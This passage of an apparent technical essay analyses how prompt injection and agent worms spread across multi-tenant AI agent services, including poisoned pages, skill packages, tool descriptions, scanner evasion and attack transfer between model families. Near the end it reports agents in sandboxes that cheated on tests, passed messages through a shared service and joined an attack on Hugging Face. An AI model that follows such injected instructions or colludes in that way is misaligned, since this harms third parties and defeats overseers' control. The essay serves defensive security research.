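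Debugging ordinary software may have a similar effect. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to include debugging and examines how testing makes each program more reliable but may also leave the programs less diverse. Copies of one model already have identical weights, but a developer who removes the attacks that are easy to find could likewise be left with a smaller set that works on nearly every copy.

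### The same weights in different contexts

Two agents that read the same poisoned web page still receive different inputs, because the rest of their contexts differ. Wang and colleagues explain that the page competes with the system prompt for the model's attention. If one agent has a strict prompt and a short task, and the other has a loose prompt and a long conversation history, the page could easily hijack one but not the other.

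In the 2025 competition, one attack template could be adapted to a new scenario by changing only the requested task. It hijacked the agent in 58 percent of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50 percent on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Within each model, some of the variation in outcome must come from differences between scenarios and some from random sampling. Separating the two would take several runs per scenario.

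In the later competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2 percent of attempts when it operated a computer through screenshots and 8.9 percent when it called tools directly. For Opus 4.5, the rates were 1.1 and 0.6 percent. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in the coding environment, but a single attempt through the graphical interface succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. VentureBeat describes this as moving the same attack from one setting to the other. However, the tasks were so different that the attack texts were very unlikely to be identical, which may explain part of the gap.

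The Opus 4.6 results also depended heavily on software around the model. With extra safeguards, attacks through the graphical interface succeeded against 57.1 percent of targets within 200 attempts, compared with 78.6 percent without them. (These percentages match 8 and 11 out of 14, so the test may have had very few targets.) Two tenants running the same weights can therefore have quite different chances of a hijack if only one uses safeguards. Other settings seem to matter less. In the 2025 competition, letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason before it answered made it only marginally more robust.

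For some models the context hardly helps. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, tested nine small open-weight models. Each ran a simulated banking agent with 16 user tasks, and the attacker had nine goals, which makes 144 combinations for each kind of attack. One simple kind hijacked Qwen-2.5-14B in all 144. Across four kinds of attack, three of the nine models failed in every case, and the most resistant failed in 82 percent. Adding a standard defence to that model's prompt raised its failure rate by about one percentage point.

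These agents were all doing much the same job, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a fleet in which one agent books flights and another reviews code. But its results come close to the all-or-nothing case. If a service ran thousands of banking agents on one of these models, a single poisoned transaction note would probably hijack nearly every agent that read it.

### Can one jailbreak make every instance fail?

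The Gradient Institute warns that a single adversarial prompt can make all of an organisation's agents fail at once, which is the strongest version of the worry about identical weights. This is literally true only if the prompt reaches every agent and θ is 1 in every context. Evidence from small open models comes close to supporting the condition on θ, but evidence from the strongest commercial models does not, since even successful attacks on them often fail on a second run in the same scenario.

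An input can hijack nearly every instance and still be very unlikely to hijack all of them. If it works 99 percent of the time and 1,000 instances read it, the chance that every one fails is only about 1 in 23,000, but the operator would still have about 990 hijacked agents. If it works half the time (θ = 0.5), the number of hijacked agents would nearly always be between 450 and 550. Sampling may save any particular agent, but its effect averages out across a large fleet, so the attacker can count on hijacking about half.

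Attackers also benefit from repetition, because many agents read the same material repeatedly, for instance when they check a shared page every morning. If readings are independent and each has a 50 percent chance of hijacking the agent, the agent has a 99 percent chance of being hijacked at least once within seven readings. An input that works only 2 percent of the time would hijack 87 percent of the agents that read it a hundred times.

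Identical weights give every instance the same weakness, but the instances will not necessarily all receive the same input or respond to it in the same way. The number of agents an attack hijacks depends on how many read it, how often they read it, and how similar their contexts are.

Shuffle sharding doesn't change anything that θ(x) depends on. Moving rose's agents to two other workers would not change how they respond to a poisoned invoice, so the method can reduce the number of hijacked agents only by keeping the input away from some of them.

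### Measurements nobody has published

The most important gap in the evidence is that Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once on each model. They did so because there were so many attacks, and they acknowledge that this can give unreliable results. One rerun is enough to show that failures are correlated, but an operator with thousands of copies would need many more to know how often each working attack succeeds.

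There is also little data on how the same attack text performs under many system prompts. The template from the 2025 competition comes closest, but the task it requested changed with the scenario. A researcher could take 100 attacks that have worked at least once, place each in 50 different deployments of one model, and run every combination 20 times. That would be 100,000 runs, fewer than half the number of attempts in the later competition. The results would show how much of the variation in success comes from the text, how much from the deployment and how much from sampling.

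Most developers do not publish even the simpler curves showing how results change with repeated attempts. In a comparison of safety documents from 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave results for Opus 4.8 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, and after 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Anthropic's figures are therefore the most informative, but they come from the company that sells the model.

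All of these results come from tests. An operator that found a poisoned document in its system could count how many of its agents had read it and how many of those had followed its instructions. A few such counts from real services would probably be better evidence of common-mode failure than any benchmark, because the agents would have the prompts, tools and histories that tenants give them.

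## How one poisoned input reaches many tenants

An operator who cannot change θ(x), the chance that input x hijacks an agent that reads it, can still try to keep x away from most agents. Shuffle sharding does this well for poison requests, which all pass through the operator's router. A poisoned input can also come from a tenant, but it can just as well come from an outsider who sends it to many tenants, a web page or package that many tenants' agents read, or another agent. The router has much less control over inputs from these last three sources.

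### A tenant that attacks its own agents

In AWS's example, the customers rainbow and rose share worker one. Suppose someone at rainbow types in a jailbreak that works. The text enters only the context of rainbow's agent. Rose's agent may be running on the same worker with the same weights, and the same text would probably jailbreak it too, but rose's agent never receives it. Shuffle sharding contributes little to this protection. A jailbreak leaves the worker running, so rose would be just as safe in a fleet where every tenant used every worker, as long as the service kept their contexts separate.

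The choice of workers starts to matter if rainbow's hijacked agent breaks out of its sandbox and takes control of its worker. Every tenant with a session on that worker is then at risk, and having a second, healthy worker doesn't undo harm done on the first. A tenant's exposure therefore depends on the chance of sharing any worker with the attacker, not all of them. With eight workers and two per tenant, that chance is 13 in 28, or 46 percent, under shuffle sharding, compared with 25 percent for fixed pairs. With 100 workers and five per tenant, it is 23 percent, compared with 5 percent for fixed groups of five.

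Shuffle sharding is therefore worse than fixed sharding at containing a breakout. It keeps tenants in service by giving each one many neighbours that overlap with it only slightly, but even a slight overlap lets a breakout spread between them. An operator who uses shuffle sharding for agents has to rely on strong barriers inside each worker, such as the separate virtual machine that AWS's clinic assistant starts for every session.

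### An attacker who writes to many tenants

An attacker can get around the limit on how many workers one tenant reaches by opening many accounts. Each account has its own shuffle shard, so with 100 workers and five per tenant, 14 accounts reach about half the fleet and 90 accounts reach all but about one worker. Poison requests from 90 accounts can therefore stop the whole service. Extra accounts help much less with poisoned inputs, because they only give the attacker more of its own agents to hijack. They help mainly if those agents can break out of their isolation.

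An attacker gains more by writing to other people's agents. Suppose an attacker emails the same poisoned invoice to 10,000 companies whose agents all run on one service. Each request looks normal, and the router correctly sends it to that company's workers, so 10,000 agents read the invoice. Shuffle sharding is working as intended, but it has no effect on how many tenants receive the invoice.

The attacker's cost grows with the number of targets, but not by much. If finding a text that works costs F and each delivery costs s, then reaching N tenants costs

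F + s × N

In an invented example, a text costs $20,000 to develop (F) and one cent to send to each target (s). Attacking one target then costs about $20,000, while attacking 10,000 costs $2.01 per target. If each company's agent needed its own text, attacking all 10,000 would cost about $200 million. Identical weights make it possible to reuse one text, although each tenant's prompt and tools still affect whether it works.

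Reuse also works for attacks more complicated than a single bad payment. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an attack that spreads between personal assistants. A human-supervised AI agent searched for one general template for each target model. The researchers then froze the template and tested it with harmful goals, documents and tasks not used in the search. They had to repeat the search for each model, and some models took far more effort than others. F therefore applies per model, and an attacker incurs it only once against a service where every tenant uses the same model.

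Because the attacker has to deliver the text to each tenant, the operator has some chances to stop the attack. Ten thousand copies of one invoice are easy to notice, and a mail filter that recognises the first few can block the rest. The attacker can reword each copy, but the new wording may not work as well as the original.

### A source that many tenants read

An attacker who puts the malicious text on a popular web page doesn't have to send it to any tenant. Suppose a service has a million tenants, and the agents of 3 percent of them consult the same page of software documentation this week. If someone poisons that page, 30,000 tenants are exposed. The number would be the same however many workers each tenant had, whether the shards were fixed or random, and even if each tenant had a private data centre, because the agents fetch the page themselves after the router has assigned the request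 to a worker.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two common sources, web pages and skill packages, on OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source program for running personal agents, and it had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. Skill packages are add-ons that agents can install and anyone may publish in a community marketplace, which scans them for malware automatically but doesn't require anyone to review them. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 51 percent of trials through a web page and 82 percent through a skill package. A trial counted as a success only if the agent stored the attack in its own settings, acted on it after a restart and later passed it on.

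The gap between web and package attacks was widest for some of the more cautious models. Against GLM-5, 39 percent of the web attacks succeeded, compared with 90 percent of the package attacks. Packages are expected to come with setup instructions, so an agent that follows them is doing roughly what its user wanted. This may be why models that were cautious about strange web pages were much less cautious about packages.

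Tool descriptions are a less obvious source of poisoned input. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which each tool has a written description for the agent to read. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* explains that a malicious tool provider can hide instructions in this description to extract private data, and that the agent cannot tell such a provider from an honest one. If a popular tool is malicious, it could expose every tenant that has connected to it.

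The same survey describes attacks that reach an agent through its long-term memory. An agent may read a document during a routine search, store part of it and act on it weeks later in an unrelated task. In one study that the survey covers, attackers inserted false memories by sending the agent ordinary queries, and 98.2 percent of the insertions succeeded. Such an attack affects only one tenant if each tenant has its own memory, but if several users share one agent and its memory, a single user can poison it for all of them. The operator's choice of workers again makes no difference, because every worker loads the same records.

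The operator could shard by source instead of by customer, much as Airbnb's gateway shards by operation, and run all agents that read a given website on the same few workers. This would contain a page that crashes workers but not one that hijacks agents, because a hijacked agent does its damage with its tenant's credentials, wherever it runs.

Dividing the source itself is more promising. An operator that keeps its own copy of a package marketplace could release each new version to 1 percent of tenants and wait a few days before releasing it to the others, as AWS does when it installs software one zone at a time. This protects the other tenants only if somebody notices the hijacks during the wait. Google's faulty policy code passed through a gradual rollout because nothing triggered it until later, and an attack that stays dormant in an agent's memory could get through the same way. The operator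 can't stage changes to pages on the open web, because each page's owner decides who gets which version.

### Agents that infect each other

Hijacked agents can also pass the input to other agents, so the attacker doesn't need a mailing list or a popular page. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated this with up to a million agents. All of them ran LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that accepts images as well as text, but each had its own name, personality and role. Each agent kept a short chat history and an album of recent images. In each round the agents paired off at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and saved the image in its own album.

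Gu and colleagues designed an image that agents were likely to choose and that made both agents in a chat produce harmful text. Each such chat copied the image into the other agent's album.

The spread follows the mathematics of an infectious disease. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image. In a random pair, the agent asking the question carries it and the one answering does not with probability c(1 − c). The image then takes hold in the second agent with probability β. There is one pair for every two agents, so new infections add βc(1 − c)/2 to the share in each round. Meanwhile each carrier has a probability γ of losing the image, for instance because newer ones push it out of the album. Together this gives

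dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

When there are few carriers, 1 − c is close to one and the share grows at a rate of β/2 − γ. β is halved because a carrier asks the question in only half of its chats. If β ≤ 2γ, the rate is zero or negative and the infection dies out, however many agents had it at the start. If β is larger than 2γ, the share settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, three-quarters of the agents end up as carriers. Raising γ to 0.2 reduces this to half, and at 0.4 the infection disappears.

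With this kind of growth, the time needed to infect a population rises slowly with its size. Gu and colleagues calculate that if every contact infects and no agent recovers, spreading from one agent to a billion takes only about 14 more rounds than spreading from one to a million. Their equation treats time as continuous. If the number of carriers instead grows by half in each whole round, the difference is about 17 rounds. By contrast, an attacker who hijacked one agent per round by hand would reach at most 32 out of 256 agents in 32 rounds.

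In the run with a million agents, the infection reached nearly all of them after 27 to 31 rounds. To save computing time, that run began with the image in 1,024 albums, although the paper's opening describes a single infected agent. By the arithmetic above, starting from one agent would have added 14 to 17 rounds. The smaller runs did start from one, and the image had reached nearly all 256 agents by round 24.

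The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. LLaVA-1.5 was a weak model even then, and agents on real services don't chat about pictures with random strangers. Gu and colleagues also had the server always pick the most likely token, which removed the randomness that would have protected some agents. Written instructions, the usual form of prompt injection, infected none of the agents in their tests.

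Two of its findings have held up better. In a population split evenly between agents running LLaVA-1.5 and agents running InstructBLIP, an image designed against both models still infected almost all of them. In some cases when Gu and colleagues allowed only a very small change to the image, it kept spreading from album to album, but fewer of the agents carrying it produced the exact harmful text as their conversations grew more varied.

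### Worms on working agent platforms

By 2026, researchers could study a real network of agents instead of inventing one. OpenClaw agents take part in group chats with people and other agents, keep their settings in ordinary text files and reload those files at every start. An attack that gets into the settings therefore survives a restart, and the agent can pass it on in the next chat. Security researchers call a program that copies itself this way a worm.

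Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials on isolated machines with unmodified OpenClaw software. They scripted only the first infected agent, and the other agents acted on their own. They tested infection through web pages, skill packages and direct chat messages, and the chat messages succeeded in 55 percent of trials. The overall success rate was 63 percent, ranging from 40 percent for Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent for MiniMax-M2.5. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate rose from 54 percent on the first attempt to 78 percent after up to three attempts.

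They also started 90 chains of infection and followed each for up to five hops, or steps from one agent to the next. Chains that spread through skill packages averaged 4.8 hops, and those that spread through web pages averaged 4.1. Direct messages averaged 3.0, because each agent reworded the message and the instructions became vaguer along the way. The most successful versions thus spread both from agent to agent, through a recommendation or a link, and from a common source, which supplied a perfect copy of the attack.

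Once an attack was in the settings, no agent removed it. In a separate test, it was still there after five restarts in all 90 trials. In terms of the *Agent Smith* equation, γ was zero unless a person stepped in.

Zhang and colleagues used these rates to project how an infection might spread among 40,000 agents if each infected one met five others per cycle of interaction. Each would infect between two and 4.2 others, depending on the model. If operators cleaned up 5 percent of infected agents in every cycle, about 95 to 97 percent of all agents would be infected in the long run. If they cleaned up half, 37 to 58 percent would be. Cleaning up more often could in principle prevent an outbreak by itself, although the paper concludes that it can't. If each infected agent infects R others, there are 1 + R infected agents before the clean-up, so the outbreak shrinks once operators remove more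 than R/(1 + R) of them. That means removing more than 67 percent per cycle for Kimi-K2.5 and 81 percent for MiniMax-M2.5, which would be very hard for the owners of 40,000 separate agents to keep up.

The projection is much less reliable than the trial results because it assumes that every agent has the same vulnerable settings and meets five new candidates each time. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, since real chats contain a lot of other traffic and people who may notice an odd request.

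An adapted version of the worm also worked on a second platform, Hermes Agent. Hermes loads skills only when a conversation needs them, and its scanner blocked all the original versions. The adapted attack got past the scanner and succeeded in 57 percent of 60 trials, compared with 91 percent for skill packages on OpenClaw with the same model.

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) studied three open-source platforms, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on repairs. On each platform, a single message started a three-hop chain with no further human action. Another three-hop chain crossed from one platform to another through a shared messaging channel, with no platform-specific changes to the attack. The infection spread when agents woke on a schedule to check their task lists, so it could move as fast as the schedule allowed. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both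 complied every time. Zha and Wang withheld most of their measurements, including the number of trials for these two models, so their work is better evidence that worms can cross platforms than of how often they would.

### Assistants that never talk to each other

An operator could close an obvious channel such as a shared chat. *Share-Borne AI Virus* examines assistants that have no such channel. Each belongs to one person, has a private workspace and memory, and acts only when its user asks. The assistants are connected only through the files people send each other. For example, Alice's assistant reads a poisoned report and stores part of it in memory. When Alice later asks for a handover note, her assistant includes the attack in the note, and Bob's assistant reads it.

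The researchers simulated this in 36 workplace and private settings, such as hospital administration and party planning, each with 3 to 12 assistants. In larger simulated environments, the attack reached 60 to 80 percent of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, and some chains were eight hops long.

These figures depend on a service run by the attacker. In the main version of the attack, an infected assistant sends each new file to this service, which inserts a clean copy of the attack. Without the service, assistants summarise and paraphrase the attack, so it degrades with every hop, as it did in OpenClaw's direct messages. An operator can block the stronger version by strictly controlling which outside addresses its agents can contact. Such controls don't seem to be standard. OpenClaw, for example, lets agents contact any public website by default.

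For a shuffle-sharded service, this may be the most awkward of the agent-to-agent attacks. Alice and Bob can be different tenants with no workers in common, and the service can pass every test of tenant isolation, since neither assistant touches the other's data. Bob uploads the file himself, so it reaches the router as an ordinary request from him.

### When overlapping shards link the fleet

In all these attacks the infection travels through chats, files and websites, not workers. None of the studies covers what would happen if workers could carry it too, but we can work this out from how shuffle sharding assigns them. Suppose an infected agent leaves something behind on its worker, such as a changed settings file or an altered package in a cache, and the next tenant's agent on that worker picks it up. Any two tenants that share a worker can then infect each other.

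Say that a tenant catches the infection through one of its k workers. Its agents carry it to the other k − 1. If the service has m tenants and n workers, each worker serves mk/n tenants on average, so one infected tenant passes the infection to about

(k − 1) × mk/n

others. The infection can keep growing once this number exceeds one, which happens when

m > n / (k(k − 1))

With 100 workers and five per tenant, chance overlaps begin to join the shards into one large group at a threshold of around 100/(5 × 4), or five tenants. With ten tenants, about eight usually belong to the same group, and with twenty, usually all do.

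Real services are far beyond the threshold. With a million tenants on 100 workers, the first infected tenant shares a worker with about 230,000 others. Together, those tenants use every worker in the fleet, so the infection can reach everyone in two steps. With fixed shards, it stays on the five workers where it started, or 5 percent of the fleet, because the tenants there use no other workers.

The table compares the two designs for that service, assuming that the attack works on every agent and that tenants retry after a crash.

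| What happens to one tenant's five workers | Other tenants harmed, fixed shards | Other tenants harmed, shuffle shards |
|---|---|---|
| A poison request crashes them | 49,999 | About 0.01 on average |
| A hijacked agent takes control of them | 49,999 | About 230,000 |
| They pass an infection on to later tenants, who spread it further | 49,999 | 999,999 |

The overlaps that make shuffle sharding so good in the top row also make it the worse choice in the other two. Infima's search for shards with limited overlap doesn't solve this, because two tenants can still share a worker or two, and one shared worker is enough to link them. Ruling out every such link requires shards with no partial overlaps, which means going back to fixed shards.

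A low success rate offers little protection either, because the threshold is a count of the tenants in which the attack succeeds. In a service with a million tenants, an attack that succeeds in only one in 100,000 still succeeds in ten, which is twice the threshold.

An operator can remove this route by wiping each worker's state before another tenant uses it. Many services already do this by giving each session a new sandbox. When Zhang and colleagues switched on OpenClaw's option to run tools in throwaway containers, their worm's success rate fell from 65 percent to zero on the four models they retested, because its changes to the settings disappeared with the container. A ban on running unapproved commands stopped the attack from doing damage on the infected machine, but agents still stored the worm and passed it on at nearly the usual rate. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration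 files that the researchers could read had the containers switched on.

Wiping a worker stops an infection from reaching the next tenant through that worker, but the infection can still spread through chats, files and shared pages. The wipe doesn't clear a tenant's stored memory, so if that memory contains the attack, the tenant brings it back to every fresh worker, just as a hijacked session can resume from its log. The operator also has to find everything else that workers share, such as the central cooldown records that let one tenant disturb another on the LiteLLM gateway.

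### A channel that nobody planned

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered how hard it can be to keep agents isolated from one another. OpenAI writes that it meant to isolate them in most training and tests, but gave them access to an internally hosted service for installing software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used this service as a message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

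Every agent could reach the same software service and leave traces there that others could read, so the agents could pass things to each other through this common source even though the sandboxes separated their machines. Placing the agents on different workers would not have prevented this.

About 95 percent of the agents involved ran the same model, yet some 500 of the 1,200 on the board never joined the attack. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack took hold joined quickly, so most of those that stayed out had probably stopped using the board by then. A few saw the attack and stayed out, which fits the evidence that copies of one model behave very similarly but not identically. Exposure seems to have mattered more than any difference in how the agents responded, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them and most never appeared on the board.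 The incident can't be used to estimate θ, because no outsider had planted a poisoned input and the agents were already looking for ways to cheat on their tests.

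## Whether different models or altered copies restore independence

An operator could also try to make its agents fail on different inputs. It could run them on models from different families (a family is a line of related models from one developer, such as Claude or Gemini), or alter each copy of one model so that an attack made for one copy fails on the others. Either approach would help a shuffle-sharded service only if the agents ended up with different weaknesses.

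### Model families as zones

Infima can make each tenant's shard span several availability zones, and an operator could apply the same rule to model families. With three families, A, B and C, each tenant gets one worker from each. If the worker running A fails, the retry goes to a worker with different weights.

Suppose that one poisoned input in ten always hijacks A and the other nine never do. The same holds for B and C, each with its own one in ten. If the families fail independently, a tenant's three workers compare like this:

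| Agents that a poisoned input can hijack | Three workers, one family | Three workers, three families |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 10% | 0.1% |
| At least two | 10% | 2.8% |
| At least one | 10% | 27% |

The chance that all three agents are vulnerable falls by a factor of 100, which helps a tenant that needs only one working agent. But an attacker who needs only one wrongful payment also benefits, because the chance that at least one agent is vulnerable nearly triples.

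Because a hijack triggers no retry, the other model families protect the tenant only if it runs all three families on the same task and compares the results. If it acts only when all three agree, 0.1 percent of poisoned inputs cause a wrongful action, compared with 10 percent for three copies of A. Another 27 percent stop the task because the models disagree, and every task requires three runs.

This example assumes that the model families are equally strong, but real families differ. If A is vulnerable to 1 percent of poisoned inputs, B to 10 percent and C to 20 percent, the chance that at least one is vulnerable to a given input is 29 percent, compared with 1 percent for a tenant that uses only A.

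### Mixed shards or separate families

The operator could instead assign each tenant a single model family, with a third of tenants on A, a third on B and a third on C. Suppose 3,000 tenants have agents that all read a web page that always hijacks A and never hijacks B or C. If each tenant's agent reads the page once, about 1,000 agents are hijacked with either mixed shards or separate families. But agents often read the same page many times. If each reading in a mixed shard goes to a random worker, 94 percent of tenants will have had at least one hijacked agent within seven readings. With separate families, only the 1,000 tenants on A are affected, however many times their agents read the page.

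Separate families also force the attacker to develop more texts. In the earlier invoice example, the attacker spent $20,000 developing one text and sent it to 10,000 companies, at a total cost of $2.01 per company. If each of three families needed its own text, the cost would rise to $6.01 per company, which would deter few thieves.

Mixed shards are better for availability. If A's developer has an outage, a third of tenants lose service under separate families, while under mixed shards every tenant still has B and C.

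A compromise is to give each tenant one main family and use the other two only when the main one visibly fails. Tenants on B would then rarely run the poisoned page on A. However, an attacker who can make B look unavailable can push its tenants onto A. One tenant could similarly force another to switch families through the LiteLLM gateway's shared cooldown records.

### Models that get the same questions wrong

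All of this assumes that families fail independently, and most of the evidence on that comes from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

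The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models missed, so it doesn't show how often they fail together. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so two people who missed the same question independently would probably choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time too.

Two models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often than others. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture, so the models that an operator would most want to combine are among the most alike. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. AWS can promise that two zones never share a building because it knows where its machines are, but an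 operator that rents models from two developers has no comparable promise that their training was independent.

Shared errors also weaken a model's ability to check another's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model marked wrong answers correct if they matched its own, so it overrated models less accurate than itself.

Smaller studies are less conclusive. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 hard science questions and found six that all four missed. With so few questions, the overlap between their specific wrong answers was not statistically significant.

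### Questions that all 67 models missed

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failure directly by counting the questions that every model got wrong. The study tested up to 67 models from 21 developers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models. The share of questions that every model gets wrong limits the accuracy of any system that picks one of the models' answers, whether by vote or by routing each question to the most suitable model, because on those questions there is no right answer to pick.

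| Test | Questions | Missed by every model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (67 models) | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder competition mathematics (67 models) | 298 | 13 (4.4%) | 2.3–7.3% |
| Programming contests (18 models) | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice (52 models) | 130 | 0 | Below 3% |
| Graduate science, written answers | 79 | 10 (12.7%) | 6.2–22% |

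The two science rows show how much the question format matters. For each of the 79 questions with written answers, at least one model got the multiple-choice version right. With four options and dozens of models, some model will nearly always guess correctly. Agents mostly do open-ended work, so the rates for mathematics, code and written answers are probably more relevant.

The counts are small, and some of the 17 mathematics questions may also have a faulty answer key or answers that the grading software misread. Chen had to re-grade everything after discovering that an earlier grader mis-scored wordy answers. The older *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) similarly found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its pool answered wrongly. The models all chose the same wrong answer on some of these questions and different wrong answers on others.

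### What pairwise correlation misses

Operators who want to combine models usually look at the correlation between the errors of each pair. Chen proves that these correlations do not determine the all-wrong rate for three or more models. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one case, all three miss the first question, and each of them alone misses one of the others. In another case, each pair of models misses one question together, and all three get the fourth right. Each model misses two questions in both cases, and each pair has exactly one miss in common, so the pairwise statistics are identical. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

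Chen's explanation for the real data is that a few questions defeat everyone. Suppose that a share q of questions defeat all models, and that on the rest each model fails independently with probability r. The chance that all m models are wrong is then

q + (1 − q) × r^m

With q = 0.05 and r = 0.2, two models both fail on 8.8 percent of questions and five models all fail on 5.03 percent. Adding more models hardly helps after that, because the rate never falls below 5 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations instead predicts a rate that keeps falling towards zero as the pool grows.

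On the first mathematics set, pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1 percent of questions, but the actual rate was about 2.5 times as high. An earlier version of Chen's analysis had put the ratio at 32 because it used a correlation measure that gives values too low for right-or-wrong outcomes. The gap is zero for two models and grows with the size of the pool, so an operator with three model families could use pairwise figures with little error.

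In a pool of 15 models, errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different developers than between models from the same developer. The average correlations were 0.46 and 0.53 on a mix of easier questions, and 0.38 and 0.40 on a harder set. In a separate comparison, repeated answers from a single model had a correlation of 0.80, while six different models of similar accuracy averaged 0.42. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using different weights, and much less from using different developers, which the zone proposal relies on.

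Combining models of unequal accuracy can make answers worse. Chen took all 455 possible trios from the pool of 15 and had each trio vote. On average, the vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member on the harder set and 2 points less accurate on the easier one, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Among models of similar accuracy, a mixed trio beat three samples from the best single model by about 2.7 points, a small gain for the added work of running three models.

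### Attacks that work on several families

Nobody designed those questions to mislead a model. Two models can both fail a mathematics problem because it is hard. Whether an attack succeeds depends more on how each model learned to treat instructions, so two models could fail the same problem and still react differently to the same poisoned invoice. Error correlations are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether an attack that works on one model also works on another.

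The best test comes from the prompt injection competition. Dziemian and colleagues tried their 2,679 successful attacks again, on 15 models, including models the attacks had not originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Ordinary attempts succeeded only 8.5 percent of the time on even the most vulnerable model. Attacks that had beaten weak models worked mainly on other weak models.

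Consider what this means for a service with 1,000 agents on Opus 4.5 that moves half of them to a second family. If all of them read an attack that works on Opus half the time, about 500 go wrong before the change. Afterwards, the number is 250 on Opus plus 220 to 405 on the other family, or 470 to 655 in total. An attack that works only on the second family would have hijacked nobody before the change and could now hijack up to 500. Adding a weaker family thus gains the operator almost nothing against the best attacks and exposes it to many lesser ones. (The transfer rates rest on only 44 attacks, so the exact numbers could easily shift.)

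Attacks seem to transfer much less well from weaker models to stronger ones. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that injections automatically optimised on open models, with full access to their weights, did not transfer to frontier models. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) rated models' answers on a harm scale from 0 to 5. Jailbreaks developed on a 70-billion-parameter model drew answers rated 4 or higher from an 8-billion-parameter model 92 percent of the time. When only answers rated 5 counted, transfers succeeded up to 24 percent of the time on the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 to 4 percent of the time on a 120-billion-parameter model. Still, in *JailBound* (2026), jailbreaks developed on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 20.8 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

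An attacker may not need one text that works on every model family if the same method can produce a new text for each. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes language models trained to write prompt injections. Their injections also succeeded against target models that weren't used in the training. If such tools become common, developing a text for a second or third family could take far less work than developing the first, and using separate families would add even less to the attacker's work.

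### How many attacks it takes to break a pool

For an operator, the practical question is how many different attacks someone would need to break most of its fleet. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, turned this into a score. For a pool of M models and a chosen share of them, such as half or all,

systemic adversarial robustness = k / M

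where k is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together compromise at least that share. The score counts a model as compromised if any one of the attacks works on it.

Suppose M identical copies always pick the most likely token, so each gives the same response to the same input. An attack that works on one copy then works on all of them, and the pool gets the lowest possible score, 1/M. Twelve copies score 1/12, or about 0.08. Twelve workers divided among three model families score 3/12 if each family needs its own attack, but 1/12 if a single attack breaks all three. The number of attacks needed to break the whole pool, k, is more useful to an operator than the score, because adding copies lowers the score without changing the attacker's task.

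Finding the true minimum is impractical for large pools, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimated it by searching for one attack that broke as many models as possible, setting those models aside, and repeating the search on the rest. The estimate can be too high if the search misses a better attack.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used this method to study distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Developers often do this with open models, so products from several companies may share a teacher. They compared two pools of open models before and after training on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and again after further training on outputs attributed to Claude Opus. The paper names both version 4.5 and version 4.6 as this second teacher. The table gives the average number of attacks needed over 100 harmful requests, which is the published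 score multiplied by the pool size.

| | Original pool | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, to break all | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Six models, to break half | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Eight models, to break all | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Eight models, to break half | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Even before any distillation, one or two attacks were usually enough to break half of either pool. The pool of six was not very diverse, since five of its models were Qwen models. The pool of eight came from five developers, about as much variety as an operator could hope for, but distilling them from a shared teacher still reduced the number of attacks needed to break the whole pool by about 30 percent.

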